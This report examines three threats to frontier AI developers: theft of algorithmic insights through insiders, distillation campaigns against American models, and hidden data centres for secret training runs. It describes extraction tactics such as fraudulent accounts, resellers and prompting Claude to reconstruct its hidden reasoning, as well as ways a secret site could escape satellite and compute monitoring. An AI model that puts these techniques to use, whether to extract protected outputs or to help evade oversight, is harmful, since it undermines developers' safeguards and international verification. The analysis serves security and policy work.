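A traffic cap can't protect research secrets, because they are too small. The most important idea in 14,000 pages might fit into one sentence. Even the full set, assuming 3,000 characters of plain text per page, comes to 42 megabytes, which would take less than six minutes to send at 1 megabit a second.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these secrets, which it calls "algorithmic insights", and explains why they are harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread over code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives. A thief can learn one from a screen, a conference talk or a conversation over dinner, and the person who gives it away may not realise it was secret.

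Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cut the requirement to an eighth, so a state whose methods were two years behind could in principle use stolen research insights to get eight times as much out of its existing chips. This would be especially valuable to a country that couldn't buy more. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because researchers published many of the advances behind this trend and a thief benefits only from those that are still secret.

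Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors against insights and define five insight security levels. The levels supplement protection for the weights, partly because someone who has the weights can deduce some of the methods behind them. Participating experts rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

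The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information that their work requires. This makes leaks less likely because fewer people know each secret. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 39 per cent when 500 people know it and 5 per cent when 50 people do. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so compartmentalisation also slows the work it protects.

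Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the two lowest levels, and could probably begin on the third, which adds formal classification of data and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, staff would work in isolated facilities shielded against stray signals, undergo government-standard vetting and accept restrictions on their travel and communications. Developers might need government help with some of these measures, which could take years to put in place. Under the framework, developers decide which insights deserve this protection.

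### Three insiders

The Manhattan Project used compartments too, but scientists at its Los Alamos laboratory discussed their work fairly freely. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, who had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. His case is a useful comparison for two recent ones at American AI companies, involving the engineers Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Alfozan denies the charge against him.

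| | Material | Time to discovery | What gave it away | Legal status, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British and American bomb research, including the plutonium bomb's design | About 8 years (1941 to 1949) | Soviet messages that American codebreakers deciphered | Confessed and convicted in 1950; served 9 years of a 14-year sentence |
| Ding | Confidential files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers | About 19 months (May 2022 to December 2023) | A further upload, then news of his start-up in China | Convicted of trade-secret theft and appealing; a judge overturned the espionage convictions |
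| Alfozan | Allegedly, recordings of dozens of meetings at OpenAI | About 2 days for the device; up to a month for the earliest alleged recordings | A recorder behind a television, then camera footage | Charged with intercepting conversations; pleads not guilty |

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and its first nuclear test, in 1949, used a close copy of the American design. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train engineers. Historians generally think that espionage saved it a year or two, and that it would have built a bomb anyway. Soviet scientists also learned from the secrets which approaches worked, so they could avoid some dead ends. Stolen AI research could help a state in the same way.

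Ding began copying files to a personal account in May 2022, though he did not take a model's weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 contained trade secrets. The material covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

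In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. In a document he circulated, the company claimed experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card at Google to make it look as though he were in the office. According to the indictment, Google questioned him about a new upload in December 2023, but it searched his past activity and found the earlier copying only after it learned of his public pitch for Zhisuan. His defence argued that many employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had shown that he used them commercially.

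In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, he knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme later in 2023, after he had copied the files. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison.

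The US then sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the target as his business network and reports that he is appealing. Sanctions don't require the proof that a criminal court does, so they don't revive the espionage case.

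OpenAI's staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The department says camera footage showed Alfozan, a Saudi national, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

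Prosecutors have since said that his computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. If so, the recording began weeks before anyone installed the device that led to its discovery. They also say that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. One, a member of the royal family, urged him to join a Saudi AI initiative, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports, and he had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days after his arrest.

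The contacts are compatible with espionage, but also with an attempt to recruit a well-paid engineer from his home country. The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, one prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements. The judge at that hearing, Alex Tse, granted bail and said there was "no spy story" at present. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for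 Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. The court has set his trial for 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. That is reassuring about the weights, but less so about research secrets, because a person can record a conversation without opening a file.

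Of the three cases, only Fuchs's has a proven direct link to a foreign government, and proving it took deciphered messages and a confession. Evidence that an employee took something doesn't show who they took it for. The falling times to discovery don't show that detection has improved, because three cases are too few and all of them involve insiders who were eventually caught.

### Warnings from inside OpenAI

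OpenAI had faced questions about its security before Alfozan joined. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from an online forum where employees discussed their technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

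Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and he said the firing was politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the 2023 incident and told the board about it before hiring him.

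These accounts conflict, and Aschenbrenner was in dispute with his former employer, but both sides accept that the break-in happened. It illustrates the problem Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, because the hacker learned about the technology from employees' messages without accessing a model.

### What the public record contains

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, but RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Neither case involved a known state operation, and both came to light because the weights appeared in public. A state that wanted a secret advantage would have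 no reason to publish stolen weights.

The most relevant breach since then was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for others and has more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026. Greig reports that its investigators attribute the attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which took account and billing information and credentials for other systems. On 24 October, attackers reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and gained access to internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data".

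Fireworks' description does not make clear whether that last phrase includes model weights. This would hardly matter for many of the models it runs. The software company Notion, for example, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Weights that a customer had privately adapted would be more sensitive. The breach also shows how a developer can depend on other companies' security. The attackers reached Fireworks through a supplier, and Notion did not learn until 6 November, almost two weeks after the second intrusion, that they might have accessed its customers' data.

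Neither the Fireworks breaches nor the Alfozan case is a confirmed theft of frontier weights. As with a search for a secret programme, how reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that some state has stolen a frontier model. If nine in ten such thefts would become public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. If only one in ten would, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. RAND's experts said that the most serious state operations rarely become public, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

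## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Distillation is harder to hide than the theft of weights because it requires querying the original model on computers that the developer or its partners control. Each query leaves a record, so the accusations made in 2026 include counts of accounts and exchanges.

### How distillation works

To distil a foreign model, called the teacher, a developer starts with a student, usually a model it has already pre-trained or downloaded. The developer sends the teacher questions in the field it cares about, saves the answers and discards those that are wrong or badly written. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until the student tends to produce the teacher's answer, word by word, when given the same question. If the examples are varied enough, the student also improves on similar questions outside the set.

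Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters review of Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. A team that has such a collection can train other models on it without querying OpenAI's models again.

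The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or score its attempts. The student then learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score for each attempt.

Collecting a model's answers costs far less than building the model. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, then 16 million answers cost $240,000. Long reasoning tasks could multiply this by ten or more, but the total would still be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs. Distillation doesn't remove all of that cost, because somebody still has to pre-train a capable student model.

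### What a student learns well and badly

A model trained on another model's answers copies its style much more easily than its knowledge. For the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little of the gap with it in factual accuracy, or on tasks that the training examples hardly covered.

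Step-by-step reasoning transfers much better. In its January 2025 technical report on the R1 model, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Training it instead on examples that R1 had generated brought it to 72.6 per cent. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so nobody disputes that this was legitimate.

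A likely explanation is that a few thousand examples can show a model how to use what it already knows, though they can't teach it facts about the whole world. A student model pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics may only need examples of how to break a problem down and check each step. This would also explain why the alleged campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

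The student model may not acquire the teacher's safeguards. If it is trained on answers to coding questions, for example, its training data will include few refusals of dangerous requests, although its developer can add safeguards separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that foreign laboratories could use the copied abilities, without safeguards, in military and intelligence systems, but gives no example of this happening.

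### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model given only the answer "204" learns which of the 1,000 possible answers is correct, but not how to reach it. It has to find a method by itself, and if one attempt in 100 succeeds, each success takes about 100 attempts on average. A reasoning trace, the record of the intermediate steps, shows a working method. This saves computing, so traces are particularly valuable to a developer that is short of chips.

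For the same reason, many developers hide their models' full reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be a good example for training a student model.

### The accusations of 2026

Three American developers complained of distillation in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic published the most detailed complaint on 23 February. It said that three Chinese laboratories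 had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought | Why Anthropic named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Data attached to requests matched senior staff's public profiles |
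| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Technical traces, and timing that fitted its product plans |

On these figures, MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that other companies had seen some of the same activity, but it didn't publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check these claims.

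On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo named no companies, but in June Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

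On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. They listed the American models each company targeted, and called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

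The release dates complicate that last criticism. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Several of the models it allegedly distilled, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later, so only later versions of DeepSeek's models could have been trained on their answers. The original V3 and R1 could have been trained on answers from the GPT-4 variants on the list.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the largest number of exchanges, 151 million between May and July, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. This is more than nine times the total for all three laboratories in February. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own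 users' conversations into Claude, some of which contained sensitive information from companies and "state-affiliated actors".

OpenAI followed on 30 September with a claim about its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the company noticed low-level activity on 1 July and stopped the campaign on 28 July, by which time it had grown to 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Outside researchers had independently reported a similar weakness in August, which supports OpenAI's account of the method but not the link to Moonshot.

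### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits architectural changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

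One way to test these claims is to see what happens when American developers make distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. An unnamed source said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. This is some evidence that Z.AI depends on distillation, though it rests on one person's account. The same month, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. If that is true, some of Z.AI's progress also comes from its own work.

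Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the updates between major releases. A shortage of chips does more harm to the pre-training behind a new flagship model. The Shanghai researchers warned that, in the long run, developers who rely too heavily on distillation may end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

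### Finding a campaign among ordinary customers

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. Over three months, that would be seven or eight a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. The number per account varied widely, however. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 of the suspicious prompts over two days, an average of only four each.

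The individual questions can look just as ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as many customers might. The purpose becomes clear only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of the prompt, all targeting the same narrow skill.

Defenders therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods or similar registration details. They also compare timing, because accounts that reach their maximum usage on the first day, rise and fall in usage together, or all switch to a new model within hours probably have the same operator. If 100 accounts with 670 exchanges each share a payment method, the defender can treat them as one source of 67,000 exchanges, far more than a busy programmer would be likely to make.

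Resellers make this copying harder to detect. They buy access through many accounts and sell it to customers the developer hasn't approved. Anthropic found one such network that used more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to laboratories, according to The Hacker News. A laboratory that buys these records can train on Claude's answers without using Claude itself, and the customers may not know their conversations were sold.

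Even an accurate detector will flag innocent customers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its latest system. Suppose that a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 that distillers control. A system that catches 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones would flag 21,600 distillers' accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent, the honest accounts flagged would outnumber the distillers' by more than four to one.

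How a provider treats suspected distillers therefore matters. When Claude Fable 5's detectors flag possible distillation, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes. The three agencies suggest the harsher step of making answers subtly less useful without telling the customer, because a distiller who knew would look for a way around it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing.

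Anthropic also says that its newer defences have cut the amount of reasoning distillers can extract by 90 to 99 per cent, though this is the company's own figure. It concedes that distillers would move to other providers if those had weaker protection.

### Is this theft, and is a state behind it?

Developers distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and companies and researchers often distil other people's models for legitimate work. The complaint against the Chinese laboratories is that they broke the developers' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

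Breaking a supplier's terms is very different from espionage. The company can close the account or sue, but the customer has not necessarily committed a crime. US officials have sometimes been careful about this distinction, as at talks in Chengdu in July, when they told Chinese regulators that "some activities" could amount to intellectual-property theft. Press coverage has been less careful. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, whereas Kratsios had written about proxy accounts and prompts that get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI said that in its own case the operators "did not break our encryption, compromise a database" or get direct access to stored conversations.

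Some of the alleged conduct is more serious than a breach of terms. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards or using other people's login credentials is fraud, whatever the purpose. Developers also have a better argument that copying a model's hidden reasoning is theft than they do for its ordinary answers. They never offered the reasoning for sale, and they took steps to protect it, as trade-secret law usually requires.

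Chinese officials reject the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and in September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards, saying on 27 July that "many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Critics elsewhere point out that American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training material.

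The charge of double standards has some merit. American lawmakers seem to think their own suppliers may be building on Chinese models, and a Senate defence bill would restrict the Pentagon's use of models "substantially derived" from certain Chinese ones, including through distillation. But the charge is not a defence against the allegations about fake accounts. Many Chinese models have open weights, and distilling a published model is different from getting around a ban on access.

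The evidence for state involvement is weaker than the evidence for distillation. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop summarises their position as tacit encouragement without direction. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred even this awareness and that their advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction. Anthropic also attributes the distillation to companies and their employees, not to government agencies.

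The documents that Reuters reviewed are consistent with this. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but government documents contain no orders for companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which they would have had less need to do if they were following state orders.

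A state can benefit from a model without having ordered its creation. Norinco's combat-support vehicle already uses a DeepSeek model. Whether DeepSeek distilled Claude for commercial reasons or on Beijing's instructions may matter little to an assessment of Chinese military power. It matters much more to a government deciding whether to punish the company or treat the episode as a hostile act by China.

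### The threat of sanctions

Congress was considering penalties before the White House memo appeared. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for such attacks and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response to any action that harmed China's interests.

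As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have sanctioned any company specifically for distillation. Two actions that autumn had other grounds. The October sanctions on five Chinese entities concerned trade secrets that Linwei Ding took from Google, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over concerns about the diversion of advanced chips to China.

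The developers' own safeguards may have reduced the pressure for sanctions. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that technical defences could reduce the need for immediate government intervention. Meanwhile, the export rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they have distilled anything.

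## Hidden data centres: what a secret AI project needs and what gives it away

A state that wants to overtake its rivals rather than copy them has to train a better model itself. A large training run takes chips, electricity, cooling, buildings, specialists and money. Each of these leaves signs that outsiders may notice, although nearly every sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Input | Signs it leaves | Who might see them | Innocent explanation |
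|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders, shipments, chips that never reach their declared address | Manufacturers, distributors, customs officers | Commercial resale or storage |
| Power | Grid connection requests, a new substation, a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night | Electricity companies, satellites | A smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine |
| Cooling | Rows of chillers or cooling towers, heat, water use | Satellites, aircraft with infrared cameras, water companies | Any other data centre |
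| Buildings | Cleared land, new roofs, backup generators, permits | Satellites, local officials, builders | Ordinary construction |
| Specialists | Job advertisements, experts who change employer or drop out of view | Colleagues, recruiters, informants | Normal commercial secrecy |
| Money | Large payments to equipment suppliers, gaps in budgets | Banks, auditors, intelligence services | Ordinary investment |

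*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, matches many of these signs to public databases. The databases it names for electricity and water belong to American agencies. An analyst studying a closed country would still have free satellite images, but would have to get most other information from suppliers, informants or intercepted communications.

A data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips, so its suppliers know a good deal about it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run one. Intelligence services can also listen for messages between a site and the people who pay for it. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that a careful project can suppress such signals, and doesn't estimate how small a site they could reveal.

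The project also needs technicians on site all the time to unplug connectors, clean optical fibres and replace failed parts, and any of them might reveal its existence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's experience of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, when unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would suffer one every half an hour.

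### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI data centres without spies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites for their database through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

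Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as a key reason why outsiders can find large sites. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate the capacity of each unit from its size and fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.
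3. Multiply by the number of units, and divide by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment. The result is the "IT power", which is the power available to the computers.
4. Multiply the IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most others, to get the peak power of the whole site.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from these. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can handle, which works out at about 212 MW.

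Permits also help check power estimates. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need air-quality permits, which list the number and capacity of their generators. For OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six power estimates based on different kinds of evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

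Where Epoch could compare its cooling model's predictions with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 140 MW, the true figure would be between 100 and 196 MW four times out of five. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

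Epoch measured these errors on sites whose owners were not trying to fool it. It can also measure only the sites it finds. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. This is well above the earlier count's 15 per cent of chips, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Most of the sites are in the United States. Many sites below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's compute.

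Like Epoch, the research company SemiAnalysis uses satellite images, in a model that it sells, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The work extends beyond the United States, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre.

### The power needed for one training run

Suppose a state trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts often count other chips in "H100-equivalents", based on how many operations they can perform per second. Including its share of the servers, network and cooling, each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 140 megawatts (MW). Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW, roughly half of it for the chips themselves.

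An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

In 145 days, the site's chips would perform roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four draft international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and this run would exceed the limits in two of the agreements. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the site would cost about $4.2 billion to build.

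Better training methods reduce these requirements. Historically, the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. If methods improve threefold a year, the same result will take a ninth of the compute two years later, and about 11,000 chips could then produce it in 145 days using 16 MW.

The table compares both figures with known sites. The figure for Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio is Epoch AI's, as reported by TechSpot, and the Google figure is from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page. *How to Catch a GPU* cites 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined 10,275 MW, and the average for mines is based on these.

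| Site or training run | Power |
|---|---|
| Meta's Prometheus | About 691 MW |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW for the computers alone |
| One building at Stargate Abilene | 147 MW |
| **The example today** | **140 MW** |
| Average American cryptocurrency mine in the survey | 75 MW |
| **The same result two years later** | **16 MW** |

Today's version would fill one building at Abilene, which Epoch has measured from public sources. The 16 MW version would be much less conspicuous. It would draw about a fifth as much power as the average cryptocurrency mine in the survey. There are also an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and that range is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

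Newer chips would shrink the site further. Google Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts of IT power for each. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. With chips that efficient, a secret project's computers would need about 5 MW for the run that takes 16 MW with H100s, though a state under export controls might not be able to get such efficient chips.

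This calculation covers one successful run. A real project would also need computing power for experiments, failed attempts and running the finished model at scale. More importantly, the 16 MW site would produce a model that somebody could have trained two years earlier. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an open American national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, 270 times as many as in the example. A secret project gets easier to hide every year if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a particular weapon, but it has to keep growing along with its rivals if the danger comes from being ahead.

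### Why a site can escape notice

A secret AI data centre can look exactly like a civilian one, because it needs the same chips, cooling and power. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who is using the computers even at sites it has studied closely, because the companies often keep their rental agreements secret. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A state might also avoid building anything new, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* considers the possibility of unreported chips inside a data centre that inspectors already know about.

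Small sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site typically has large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that size. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A facility with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller sites.

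A state could also spread one training run over many sites. Developers normally keep chips together because the chips constantly exchange results, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and send each other less data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that this could keep each site below proposed monitoring thresholds, at a rising cost, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection in response. Spreading the work makes the buildings harder to detect, but it creates other evidence of the project. It wastes some computing, so the state needs more chips in total, and more sites mean more deliveries and more people who know something.

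A state that steals a model's weights does not have to train the model itself. Running it on a thousand H100s would take about 1.4 MW of power, well below the size at which satellite searches are reliable. Using the model on a large scale would take more chips and be easier to detect.

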